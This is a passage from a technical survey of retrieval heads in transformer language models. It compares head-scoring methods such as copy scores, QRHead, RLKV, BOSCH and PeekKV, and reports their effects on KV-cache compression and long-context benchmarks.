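It is therefore well established that recall depends on a small set of heads, but which heads belong to that set is less certain. When Bayram also applied a stricter score based on the answer tokens, the two detectors' lists shared 22% of their combined heads for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for OLMo-2-7B.

Random heads can also be too easy a comparison, because retrieval heads are unevenly distributed over the layers and masking a head may do more harm in some layers than in others. *HeadMem* (2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which each random set takes one head from the layer of each detected head. The model then answers several needle questions about 32,000 tokens of text. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the 16 detected heads did more damage than masking any of 23 random sets, but in Llama-3.1-8B it did more damage than 20 of the 23. Much of the harm from the random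 sets came from two heads in layer 8 that the detector had missed. Five of the sets contained one of these heads. With that head left unmasked, those sets scored between 69.0 and 86.1, compared with 54.4 for the detected heads. A compression method that relied on the detector would have given these two heads a small cache.

Masking can mismeasure a head's effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that setting a head's output to zero produces a state that never occurred in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input. Masking is also easy to implement incorrectly. Huang found existing code that zeroed part of the layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of correct masking, and the two methods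 shared none of their five most important heads.

Masking can also understate a head's importance because other heads compensate for its loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives another reason, based mainly on experiments on single neurons. Many components that seem to compensate for a deletion were already opposing the deleted signal. Deleting the signal also removes their opposition, so the net loss is smaller than the signal's true contribution.

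The copy score recognises only verbatim copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that it can therefore miss heads that serve paraphrase or reasoning. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained Llama-3-8B for each of several tasks and compared the heads' scores. The scores for two question-answering tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The similarity was 0.44 between one of these tasks and a task that involved citing the right document by number.

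Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can use the right retrieval heads and still perform poorly. They trained one copy of the model on real questions about multiple documents and another on artificial lists of keys and values, then took retrieval heads that both copies used and inserted their outputs from the first copy into the second. The second copy's F1 score on the real questions rose from 0.48 to 0.73, while doing the same with random heads gave 0.50. In some other pairings the procedure did not help, and in a few it made performance worse. Where it worked, the weaker model had been using suitable heads, but their outputs were less useful.

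### From masked heads to a smaller cache

Wu and colleagues suggested that one might keep the full cache for the retrieval heads and drop most of it for the other 95%. Their masking results do not establish this. Masking 50 random heads leaves some 950 others intact, so the needle score shows only that the model can spare any 5% of heads drawn from the non-retrieval heads, not that it can spare the long-range memory of all of them at once.

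In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) masked the heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time, ranked them by how much accuracy fell on a key–value lookup task, and kept the top 10 of 512. They replaced the rest with recurrent units, which summarise the past in a state of fixed size, and trained the new model to imitate the original. It scored 99.0% on the lookup task, against 99.3% for the original and 13.2% for a version with no attention heads. Its average score on five tasks that depend heavily on retrieval or reasoning was 95% of the original's. Ten heads can therefore carry nearly all of a small model's exact recall if the rest of the model has been trained to work without the other heads, but cache eviction involves no such retraining.

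Components specialise even more sharply in models that combine attention with recurrent layers. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three such models, and retrieval fell to zero. Keeping just 15% of the attention heads preserved retrieval almost perfectly.

With grouped-query attention, retrieval heads use a larger share of the KV cache than their share of the query heads. Bayram counted 47 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, or 4.6% of its query heads. Each KV head in the model serves four query heads, and those that serve any retrieval heads serve 1.5 of them on average. The 47 heads therefore depend on roughly 30 of the model's 256 KV heads, and keeping every entry they use would take about 12% of the full cache.

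### Training models through their retrieval heads

If retrieval heads cause recall, then teaching a model to avoid the mistakes it makes without them should improve its use of long texts. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a method called RetMask:

1. They computed copy scores on needle tests and made a second version of the model with the retrieval heads masked. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this meant 40 heads.
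2. They gave both versions the same 294,000 or so user requests from a public collection of chats.
3. They trained the original model to prefer its own normal answer to the answer of the masked version.

The third step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. For a request *x* with normal answer *y*₊ and masked answer *y*₋, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)$$

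π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the normal answer becomes more likely relative to the masked one.

When asked to introduce a company whose name and address appeared in the request, the model with its retrieval heads masked shortened the name to that of the company's city and got the street wrong. With other heads masked instead, the model reproduced both correctly. Retrieval heads therefore matter even when the text to be copied is only a few dozen tokens away.

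Preference training against a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its retrieval heads masked raised the model's average score on HELMET, a set of long-context tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens, although the training requests averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495. As a control, Ma and Okazaki repeated the procedure with 40 other heads masked, and the model scored 47.19. About a third of the gain therefore came from training against a damaged model and was not specific to retrieval heads.

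| HELMET task, 128,000 tokens | Before training | Other heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Answers with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Summaries | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 46.40 | 47.19 | 48.68 |

The advantage over the control appears mainly in citation and re-ranking, which require the model to refer back to particular passages. There is no advantage in synthetic recall, the task most like the needle test, but the model had little room to improve there.

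The other models gained less. Qwen3-8B went from 44.73 to 45.62, while masking other heads gave 45.48. Ma and Okazaki also report a control with randomly chosen heads that beat RetMask by 0.24 points, although the task scores they list for it average lower. Two Olmo-3 models improved by about half a point at 64,000 tokens, their maximum. The researchers attribute the differences to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama-3.1, a few heads have high scores and masking them ruins the answer. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3, the remaining heads compensate, so the answers with and without masking differ less and the model has less to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but four models with one training run per setting are not enough to establish it.

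The copy scores give some further support. The loss does not refer to particular heads, yet in Llama-3.1 the average copy score rose by 0.051 for the 40 heads that the researchers had masked to produce the bad answers, and by 0.001 for all the others.

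## Other ways to identify the heads that matter

Because the copy score counts only verbatim copying, it can miss heads that a model needs for other tasks. Suppose a lease says the tenant must leave by 30 June, and a user asks whether the tenant may stay through July. The correct answer is "no", which isn't in the clause, so every head that helped the model read the clause scores zero. The same happens when a model ranks passages and writes only their numbers, or when it combines two facts into a third. If a compression method kept a full cache only for heads with high copy scores, the model could lose these abilities and still pass needle tests.

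Lin and colleagues dropped the copying requirement when they moved from needle tests to question answering. They scored heads by the share of attention that falls on the supporting facts, excluding attention sinks and nearby tokens. Other researchers have measured how the model's answers change when a head has only a short cache.

### QRHead and attention from the question

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* introduces QRHead, a test that measures attention while the model reads the question, before it writes anything. Each example consists of a question *q*, a set of documents, and a label for the documents that hold the evidence. The test needs no answer. With *D*\* for the tokens of the evidence documents, the score of head *h* is

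$$\text{QRscore}_h(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in D^*}\alpha^{(h)}_{i,j}$$

If the question has four tokens, and the head places 0.02, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.18 of each token's attention on the evidence, its score is the average, 0.15. The researchers average this score over the examples and keep the highest-scoring heads, 16 in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama-3.1-70B.

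For long texts, they used 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of chat histories about 115,000 tokens long, to select heads. For re-ranking (reordering the passages a search engine returns), they used 128 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. Small samples seem to suffice, since three separate samples of 128 questions produced lists for Llama-3.1-8B that shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads.

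The lists from QRHead and the copy score differ more. In Llama-3.1-8B, they share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Two random lists would share about 1 and 4. Masking the top 32 QRHeads almost destroyed needle retrieval, but masking the top 32 copy heads did much less damage. This is surprising, because the copy heads came from needle tests and the QRHeads from chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was clear with 16 masked heads and smaller with 32.

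The researchers then used the heads to search for relevant passages. The model reads the passages and the question, and each passage's score is the attention it receives from the question, averaged over the chosen heads. Some passages attract attention whatever the question, so the researchers subtract the score each passage gets when the question is just "N/A". They compared four choices of heads, each with 16 heads except "all heads". Re-ranking quality is scored from 0 to 100, and recall is the percentage of the evidence that appears among the five top-scoring passages.

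| Heads that score the passages | Llama-3.1-8B, re-ranking | Llama-3.1-8B, LongMemEval recall | Qwen2.5-7B, re-ranking | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
| Copy heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRHeads | 47.5 | 85.6 | 31.9 | 83.2 |

Averaging over all heads worked worse than averaging over either selected set, because most heads add noise to the signal from the few that find the evidence.

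QRHead changes both the score and the data used to identify heads. To separate the two effects, the researchers applied the new score to needle tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads chosen this way reached 46.8 for re-ranking and 83.4 for recall. The new score therefore accounts for most of the improvement in re-ranking and about half of that in recall.

The gains are smaller once the model has to answer from the passages it found. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.2% of LongMemEval questions correctly when the selected heads chose the ten best passages, 58.4% when a separate embedding model chose them, and 58.1% when all heads did. On CLIPPER, which tests whether a model can check claims against whole books, accuracy with the three best chapters was 46.5% with the selected heads, 38.8% with the embedding model and 43.8% with all heads. The heads used for CLIPPER were also selected on the chat histories,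 so the selection carried over to a quite different kind of text.

### Distractors and reading conditions

A head can earn a high QRscore by attending strongly to everything that resembles the question. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore compare the attention *s* on the right passage *d*⁺ with the attention on the wrong ones:

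$$S(h)=\frac{\exp\big(s^h(d^+)/t\big)}{\exp\big(s^h(d^+)/t\big)+\sum_i\exp\big(s^h(d^-_i)/t\big)}$$

Suppose one head puts 0.30 of its attention on the right passage and 0.30 on a near-duplicate, while another puts 0.10 on the right passage and 0.01 on the near-duplicate. The first head has the higher QRscore. With *t* = 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.50 for the first head and 0.71 for the second.

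Tran and colleagues used 1,000 questions, each with 49 misleading passages, to select eight heads per model. In Qwen3-4B, these contrastive heads averaged 52.4 over 15 re-ranking datasets, compared with 48.6 for QRHeads and 49.2 for all heads. The difference was largest on Quora, where the task is to find a duplicate of a question among many similar ones. The contrastive heads scored 81.2 there, compared with 71.3 for all heads and 61.0 for QRHeads. In Llama-3.1-8B, their average advantage over QRHeads was only 0.8 points.

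A set of heads that ranks passages better isn't necessarily better for setting cache size. The first head in the example is poor at identifying relevant passages, but it still draws 0.30 of its output from the right passage and would lose that part if the cache dropped the passage's entries.

Which heads score well also depends on how the model reads the text and the question. *HeadMem* ranks heads by the attention from a question to the answer tokens, but the model processes the text first and reads the question separately. The top 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B mostly match tokens, much as induction heads do, and the top two are in layer 2. Tran and colleagues put the question and passages in one prompt, and the heads they found cluster in the middle layers. Similar-sounding measures of attention mass can therefore select heads with different mechanisms.

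### Heads that a chain of thought depends on

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, looked for the KV heads whose compression spoils this process. Their method, RLKV, gives each KV head a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes two versions of its output:

$$o_h=\alpha_h\,o^{\text{full}}_h+(1-\alpha_h)\,o^{\text{local}}_h$$

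The full version attends to all earlier tokens, and the local version attends only to the first 128 and the latest 256. The model's own weights stay fixed, so training adjusts just one number per KV head:

1. The model writes four solutions to a mathematics problem with the current gates.
2. Each solution earns a reward if its final answer is correct.
3. Reinforcement learning moves the gates towards values that make the better solutions more likely, while a penalty on the average gate pushes all of them towards zero.

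A gate stays high only if closing it makes the model solve fewer problems. At first, training tended to collapse because the penalty kept pushing the gates closed even as the model solved fewer problems and the reward signal faded. Du and colleagues therefore trained on 3,000 problems that the model could already solve. They also weakened the penalty as the average reward fell, and removed it when the average was below about 0.5.

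After training, the heads with the highest gates keep their full cache, and the others keep only the first 16 and most recent 64 tokens. On Math500, a set of competition problems, a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.0% with its full cache. With 60% of the cache removed, it scored 78.0% under RLKV and 69.0% under DuoAttention, which trains similar gates on a synthetic recall task. It scored 56.8% under R-KV, which tries to evict redundant tokens from every head, and 6.0% under H2O. On the easier GSM8K problems, where the choice of heads mattered much less, it scored 79.5% under RLKV, 79.1% under R-KV and 77.8% under DuoAttention.

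Du and colleagues describe the reasoning-critical heads as distinct from retrieval heads, which they identify with DuoAttention. Their evidence is how accuracy changes when they compress each set, rather than a count of shared heads. In the reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell much faster when they started by compressing the heads with the highest RLKV gates than when they started with retrieval heads or random heads. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the two kinds of head were about equally sensitive, so the sets could overlap considerably, at least in that model.

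The errors also differed. When retrieval heads lost their cache, the model usually kept writing fluently but ran out of space before reaching an answer. It more often gave a wrong answer or fell into a loop when reasoning-critical heads lost theirs. In one published example, the model keeps repeating that 1111 is 7 × 11 × 13, which is actually 1001. Qwen3-4B-Thinking did not follow this pattern on two benchmarks under the heaviest compression.

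*Random Attention* (2026) suggests another explanation for some of this damage. Its method keeps the whole prompt and evicts other tokens at random within each head, and it matches the strongest scoring method across four models and six reasoning tasks. The written reasoning survives this eviction because the model restates what it still needs and every head stores its own copy. The prompt is more fragile, and a compressed head in RLKV loses most of it, so some reasoning-critical heads may matter chiefly because they attend back to the problem statement.

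Researchers can also study reasoning by changing a single head's output and measuring the effect on the model's prediction. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads in this way for ten roles in a deduction, such as selecting a premise or reading a fact, and compares the rankings across three prompt formats. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formats shared at least three of the top five heads for every role. For longer lists of top heads, agreement fell to between 40% and 70% in most of the reading roles. A cache policy has to rank every head, including those on which the formats disagree.

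### Six rankings on the same models

In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of ranking heads, adapted from earlier work on interpretability, pruning and efficient attention. They tested each ranking by restricting a chosen share of KV heads to the latest 1,024 tokens. Where several query heads share a KV head, they averaged the query heads' scores, which worked better than taking the maximum. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, which scores 99.1 on the needle tests and 57.1 on LongBench with no heads restricted. The last row is BOSCH, their own search method.

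| Method | Which heads it restricts first | Needle, 25% restricted | Needle, 50% | Needle, 75% | LongBench, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAM | Those with most attention mass inside the window | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 | 33.0 |
| APL | Those whose attention peaks near the end of the answer | 98.0 | 67.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 |
| PROXY | Those with attention concentrated in few blocks of text | 97.8 | 71.6 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
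| QADA | Those whose keys predict little attention outside the window | 95.2 | 75.9 | 46.1 | 30.0 |
| RAZOR | Those that attend least to earlier matches in repeated random text | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 29.2 |
| FISHER | Those whose loss-relevant attention lies inside the window | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 34.7 |
| BOSCH | Those that a joint search finds expendable | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 41.8 |

All six rankings do well on needle tests when a quarter of the heads are restricted. APL does best at that share but is by far the worst when three quarters are restricted. Even restricting a quarter does not work well in every model, since APL scored only 22.9 at that share in Qwen3-1.7B. RAZOR is the strongest of the six on needle tests at 75% but the weakest on LongBench at 50%, as one might expect from a ranking based on a test with repeated tokens.

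Ghaddar and colleagues also compared which heads each method chose. FISHER and RAZOR chose relatively similar heads, although FISHER measures effects on the loss and RAZOR measures an attention pattern. DCAM and APL chose heads similar to each other's but not to those of FISHER and RAZOR, while PROXY and QADA each chose rather different heads. Rankings with similar benchmark scores tended to share more heads.

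### Choosing heads jointly

All six rankings score the heads while the model is intact. But restricting one head can make its duplicate essential, and no fixed ranking can express that. BOSCH instead searches for a set of heads that works as a whole. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with eight KV heads each, so there are 288 yes-or-no choices, far too many combinations to try. The search has three stages:

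1. Starting from the top layer, it looks for the least harmful heads to restrict in each layer, with the layers above already restricted, and records how much accuracy falls.
2. It gives each layer a quota, restricting more heads in the layers where the loss was small.
3. It searches over the heads of several layers together, within those quotas.

Each trial measures accuracy on 64 synthetic needle tests of 32,000 tokens. The search's maximum running time on eight graphics processors ranges from 4 to 14 hours, depending on the model, while the fixed rankings take less than an hour.

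BOSCH beat every fixed ranking in all four models and at all four shares of restricted heads that Ghaddar and colleagues tested. In Qwen3-8B with 75% of heads restricted, its needle score was 7.8 points higher than the best ranking's. The first stage alone scored 41.9, while the full search scored 72.7. That difference overstates the benefit of choosing heads jointly, because the first stage also restricts the same share of heads in every layer.

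BOSCH's choice of heads changed with the target: between 26% and 30% of the heads it restricted at the 25% level regained full attention at the 50% level. A fixed ranking would give 0%, and a random choice of half the heads would give 50%. Some of this turnover could be noise in the search. Ghaddar and colleagues tested this by putting the heads that had regained full attention back into the larger restricted set, in place of randomly chosen members, and Qwen3-8B's needle score fell from 90.3 to 79.5. But replacing members of an optimised set would probably lower its score whichever heads took their place. The test supports their view that heads depend on one another, but it doesn't show how much of the turnover comes from that dependence.

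### Using the heads during generation

If QRHeads find relevant text, the rest of the model should benefit from their attention. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first examined a task in which the model follows a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, its QRHeads still ranked the correct link in the top 5% by attention, but the attention mass on it had shrunk.

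Their method, DySCO, raises that mass at every decoding step. It runs the model only as far as its QRHeads, averages their attention over tokens, and blends the result with the averages from earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that holds at least 95% of this average, up to a fixed maximum. Finally, it runs the whole model and adds log β to these tokens' scores before the softmax in every head. If the selected tokens held a share *m* of a head's attention, they now hold

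$$m'=\frac{\beta m}{1+(\beta-1)m}$$

With β = 2.5, a share of 0.10 becomes about 0.22. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of harder questions about long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER. Ye and colleagues had chosen the heads on Natural Questions and used the same ones for every task.

The controls show how much of the gain comes from the choice of heads. One used random heads, and another chose the tokens before generation and kept boosting the same ones.

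| Qwen3-8B | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path task, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal decoding | 43.4 | 19 |
| DySCO with QRHeads | 51.2 | 33 |
| DySCO with random heads | 47.0 | 20 |
| DySCO with a fixed set of tokens | 47.5 | 23 |

On the path task, almost all of the gain depends on using QRHeads. On LongBench v2, random heads provide nearly half of the gain, and the remaining 4.2 points amount to at most 11 questions. The fixed set falls short on both tasks because the model needs different tokens at different steps.

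DySCO saves no memory and makes decoding about 1.7 times slower. It merges the scores of 16 heads and applies one list of tokens to all heads. This is less risky than eviction because a token left off the list stays in the cache and can be selected at a later step.

### What each kind of test can miss

| Kind of test | Examples | What it measures | Heads it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Copy score, RAZOR | Whether attention falls on a token that the model is copying, or on an earlier match | Heads that serve paraphrase, ranking or inference |
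| Attention mass | QRHead, Tran and colleagues' contrastive score | How much attention goes from the question to the evidence, in total or relative to distractors | Heads that read the evidence only while the model writes, and heads with little mass on it but a large effect |
| Change in output | Masking a head, replacing its output | How far the model's prediction changes when one head changes | Heads whose work another head can take over |
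| Task reward | RLKV, BOSCH | Whether the model still succeeds when some heads have a short cache | Heads that matter only for tasks unlike those used in the selection |

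## How the active heads change between reading and answering

Attention heads start and stop retrieving from one token to the next, so a ranking that gives each head a single number for a whole model or task misses these changes. The heads most active at the end of the prompt only partly overlap with those most active during the answer. Most eviction methods choose what to delete after the prompt ends and before the answer begins.

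### Which heads copy at each step

Lin and colleagues applied the copy score to single tokens. A head is active at a step if the token the model writes at that step is one the head copies from the needle. The needle contained a "magic word", a random string of letters and digits that no model could have memorised.

| Model | Active heads per step, on average | Heads active at least once | All heads | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Overlap with the previous step |
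|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 | 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 | 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 | 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 | 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 | 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The fixed top 20 are the heads with the highest average scores. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical lists score 1, but 13 active heads can't score above 0.65 against the fixed top 20, even if all 13 are in it. An overlap of 0.35 between 13 active heads and the fixed top 20 means they share eight or nine heads. An overlap of 0.28 between two consecutive steps with 13 active heads each means they share about six.

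Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with longer fixed lists. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity fell to 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100, from which they concluded that even a broad fixed list leaves most of the active heads out. Their figures imply the opposite. With *A* for the active heads and *F* for the fixed list, the number of shared heads is the similarity *J* times the size of the combined list, which has at least 100 members:

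$$|A\cap F| = J\cdot|A\cup F|\ \ge\ 0.1236\times 100\approx 12.4$$

On average, at least 12.4 of the 13.0 active heads are in the top 100. The similarity falls because a longer list adds mainly heads that are idle at that step. The same calculation puts at least 89% of the active heads in the top 100 in each of the other four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 heads copy something at some point, but the top 100, a tenth of the model's heads, do nearly all the copying.

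### Masking the heads that are active now

Lin and colleagues tested whether the currently active heads matter more than the fixed ones by running every step twice. They used the first run to find the active heads and discarded its token, then masked those heads and generated the token again. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads, on average, from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads made retrieval fail at almost every text length and needle position, while masking either comparison set made it fail at only some. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, where they identified active heads by their attention to those facts.

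The comparison favours the active heads because the experimenters pick them after seeing which token those heads are about to copy. A fixed list of the same length always includes some heads that are idle at that step. The test shows that the active heads do the copying, but it doesn't show that a longer fixed list would leave some of them out.

Other heads could only partly replace the active ones. As the researchers masked more active heads, some of the fixed top 20 took up copying, between 4.5 and 7 of them at the step with the most replacements. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were masked.

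If the model's internal state could be used to predict which heads would copy next, a cache could be adjusted for them in advance. Lin and colleagues looked for such a signal in the last layer's output vector at each step. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the vector's components and the weighted sum of the heads' scores that correlate most strongly with each other. The correlation was 0.966 for scores at the same step, 0.931 one step ahead and 0.915 two steps ahead. These values describe only the most predictable pattern in the scores, which could be as simple as whether the model is copying the magic word at all.

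Predicting individual heads is harder. A small neural network predicted them well, with an F1 score of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it did so for the current step, using a vector that the model computes after that step's heads have acted. The experiments therefore do not show whether one can predict the individual heads that a cache would need to serve next.

### Heads that are always active

The same heads can take part in every retrieval but be active at different steps within it, so these results are compatible with the finding of Wu and colleagues that 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K are active in every run. Wu and colleagues count a head as active in a run if it copies even one token. A head that copies only "Dolores" from the ten-word sandwich needle in every run is always active by that measure, but active at one step in ten by the measure of Lin and colleagues.

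For eviction, the heads' activity over the whole answer matters more than their activity at any single step. If a head reads an entry only at the fortieth step, the cache still has to hold that entry for the first thirty-nine. An eviction method therefore has to estimate the heads' activity before most of the answer exists.

### Predicting a head's activity over the whole answer

Go and Park measured how well different early signals predict this activity. They scored each head at each step by the attention mass it places on its most-attended token, excluding the attention sink and the most recent tokens. Summing these scores over the whole answer gives a reference ranking of the heads. They then ranked the heads by their scores at one early step and computed the rank correlation with the reference, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

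The head ranking from the last prompt token had an average correlation of 0.58 with the reference, while the ranking from the first generated token, one step later, reached 0.77. The heads' relative importance changes substantially between processing the prompt and generating the answer.

Code was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.41 for the first generated token on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. HumanEval answers open with an average of about five tokens of formatting, such as the line that starts a code block or the keyword that begins a function definition. Attention at these tokens is a poor guide to which heads matter for the rest of the program. Go and Park call them format tokens and skip them, along with articles and punctuation. A parser classifies the code, so in "import numpy", "import" is format and "numpy" is content. When heads were ranked at the first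 content token instead, the correlation on HumanEval rose to 0.77.

Skipping format tokens hardly changed the correlation on RULER and LongBench, but it affected accuracy. When Go and Park kept 3% of Llama-3.1-8B's cache on RULER, accuracy was 81.1% with signals from the first content token, 61.0% with signals from the first generated token (whether or not it was a format token), and 66.4% with signals from the last 32 prompt tokens. A good correlation over all heads therefore doesn't guarantee a good cache, which also depends on the top few heads and on the tokens each head keeps.

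### From one look to head budgets

PeekKV, the method Go and Park built on these measurements, postpones eviction until the model has processed one content token:

1. After prefill, the model goes on writing with its full cache until it reaches the first content token.
2. At that token, each query head gets the score described above. PeekKV adds up the scores of the query heads that share a KV head.
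3. It divides each KV head's total by the sum over the whole model and sets the head budgets in proportion to these shares.
4. Within each budget, it keeps the entries whose removal would change the attention output most at that step. It also keeps the last eight prompt tokens in every KV head.
5. It evicts the other prompt entries, and the model continues from where it stopped.

With *Ŝ* for a KV head's share of the total score, *N* for the number of KV heads in the model and *b* for the average budget, the budget of KV head *g* is

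$$c_g=\min\big(r+\hat S_g\,N(b-r),\ c\big)$$

where *r* is a minimum for every KV head and *c* a maximum. On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, the settings were *N* = 256, *b* = 1,581, *r* = 8 and *c* = 15,689, which is about the length of the prompt. A KV head with 0.1% of the total score keeps 411 entries, one with 1% keeps 4,035, and one with 4% reaches the maximum and keeps practically the whole prompt. In practice, the top tenth of the KV heads received 44% of the budget, and more than half received less than half of an equal share.

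This unevenness protects against mistakes in choosing tokens. A single step may give a low score to an entry that the model will need twenty tokens later, but a KV head that keeps most of the prompt will probably still have it.

### Results and cost

The comparison includes Ada-KV, which sets each head's budget from attention during prefill, and HeadKV, which fixes its estimates of each head's importance in advance. The percentages are shares of the prompt's cache.

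| Test and cache kept | Full cache | SnapKV | Ada-KV | HeadKV | PeekKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER, 10% | 93.9 | 70.4 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 1.5% | 50.8 | 42.2 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval, 40% | 69.5 | 37.8 | 53.0 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| Mistral-7B, RULER, 10% | 85.8 | 55.4 | 61.9 | 67.1 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B, LongBench, 1.5% | 43.0 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 39.2 |
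| Mistral-7B, HumanEval, 40% | 42.1 | 11.0 | 21.3 | 35.4 | 31.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, PeekKV keeps 95.7% of the full-cache accuracy on RULER with a tenth of the cache, and 95.9% on LongBench with 1.5%. On HumanEval, it solves four more problems than the full cache. In Mistral-7B, it keeps only 88.5% of the full-cache accuracy on RULER, and a refined version of HeadKV beats it there by 3 to 4 points when the cache shrinks to 3% or less. For a fair comparison, Go and Park discarded the tokens generated during the look and had the model regenerate them from the compressed cache. In normal use, PeekKV would keep the original tokens.

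Go and Park also put the prefill signals back one at a time. Choosing tokens by prefill attention, with head budgets still set by the look, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 0.6 points on RULER and 5.5 on HumanEval. Setting the budgets from prefill as well raised the total loss to 11.2 points on RULER and 9.8 on HumanEval. Nearly all of the benefit on RULER therefore came from the budgets, though replacing the signals in the other order might give a different split.

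One content token is sometimes not enough. With 3% of the cache on RULER, adding a second content token raised the score by 6.2 points, mostly in tasks that ask for lists of frequent words. Using only the first found the right words but lost the later tokens of words that span several tokens. With 10% of the cache, even eight content tokens added only 2.7 points.

PeekKV's main drawback is that it does not reduce peak memory, because the full cache must stay in place during the extra steps before compression. It therefore can't help when a prompt's full cache doesn't fit on the processor. The delay is short, with a median of two extra steps over all the tests and five on HumanEval. For a prompt of 15,715 tokens, the cache then shrinks from 1,964 to 197 MiB. The whole compression takes 139 milliseconds and makes each later token about 2 milliseconds faster, so it saves time overall after 71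 tokens.

Looking at the start of the answer also requires a question, so it can't help with question-agnostic compression. Go and Park leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Why a prefill score can miss an entry within one head

PeekKV's correlations concern the importance of whole heads, but the tokens each head attends to also change. An induction head, for instance, attends to a cached token only when the token before it appears again.

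Suppose a compression method scores each head separately and lets one head keep two of four cache entries. The last prompt token gives the entries attention masses of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so the method keeps the first two. The first answer token would have given them 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80. The method has therefore evicted the entry that the head would have read most, even though it didn't average scores over heads.

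Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeferKV*, measured how common such misses are, using 360 examples from summarising and code completion in three models. For each head, they listed the 512 prompt tokens that received the most attention from the ninth answer token onwards, and checked how many of these an earlier query would have selected. Using the query from the first generated token instead of the last prompt token raised this share by 5.2 percentage points. Each further generated token raised it by only about 0.7 points. The jump at the boundary is modest on average, and many of the entries that a head will read can already be identified from its prefill attention.

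Their method, DeferKV, waits for the first generated token and adds its attention to that of the last 31 prompt tokens, giving earlier tokens less weight. It otherwise follows SnapKV, including how it divides the budget. On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 1,024, DeferKV averaged 81.4 over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, compared with 66.4 for SnapKV and 93.5 for the full cache. Better timing can recover much of the loss without changing how heads share the budget. Part of the gain may come from the one extra token that DeferKV generates with the full cache, an advantage that Go and Park removed from their own tests. On LongBench with Qwen3-8B, leaving out the generated token lowered the score by 1.7 points, and weighting all queries equally lowered it by 0.7.

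### Drafting an answer instead of waiting

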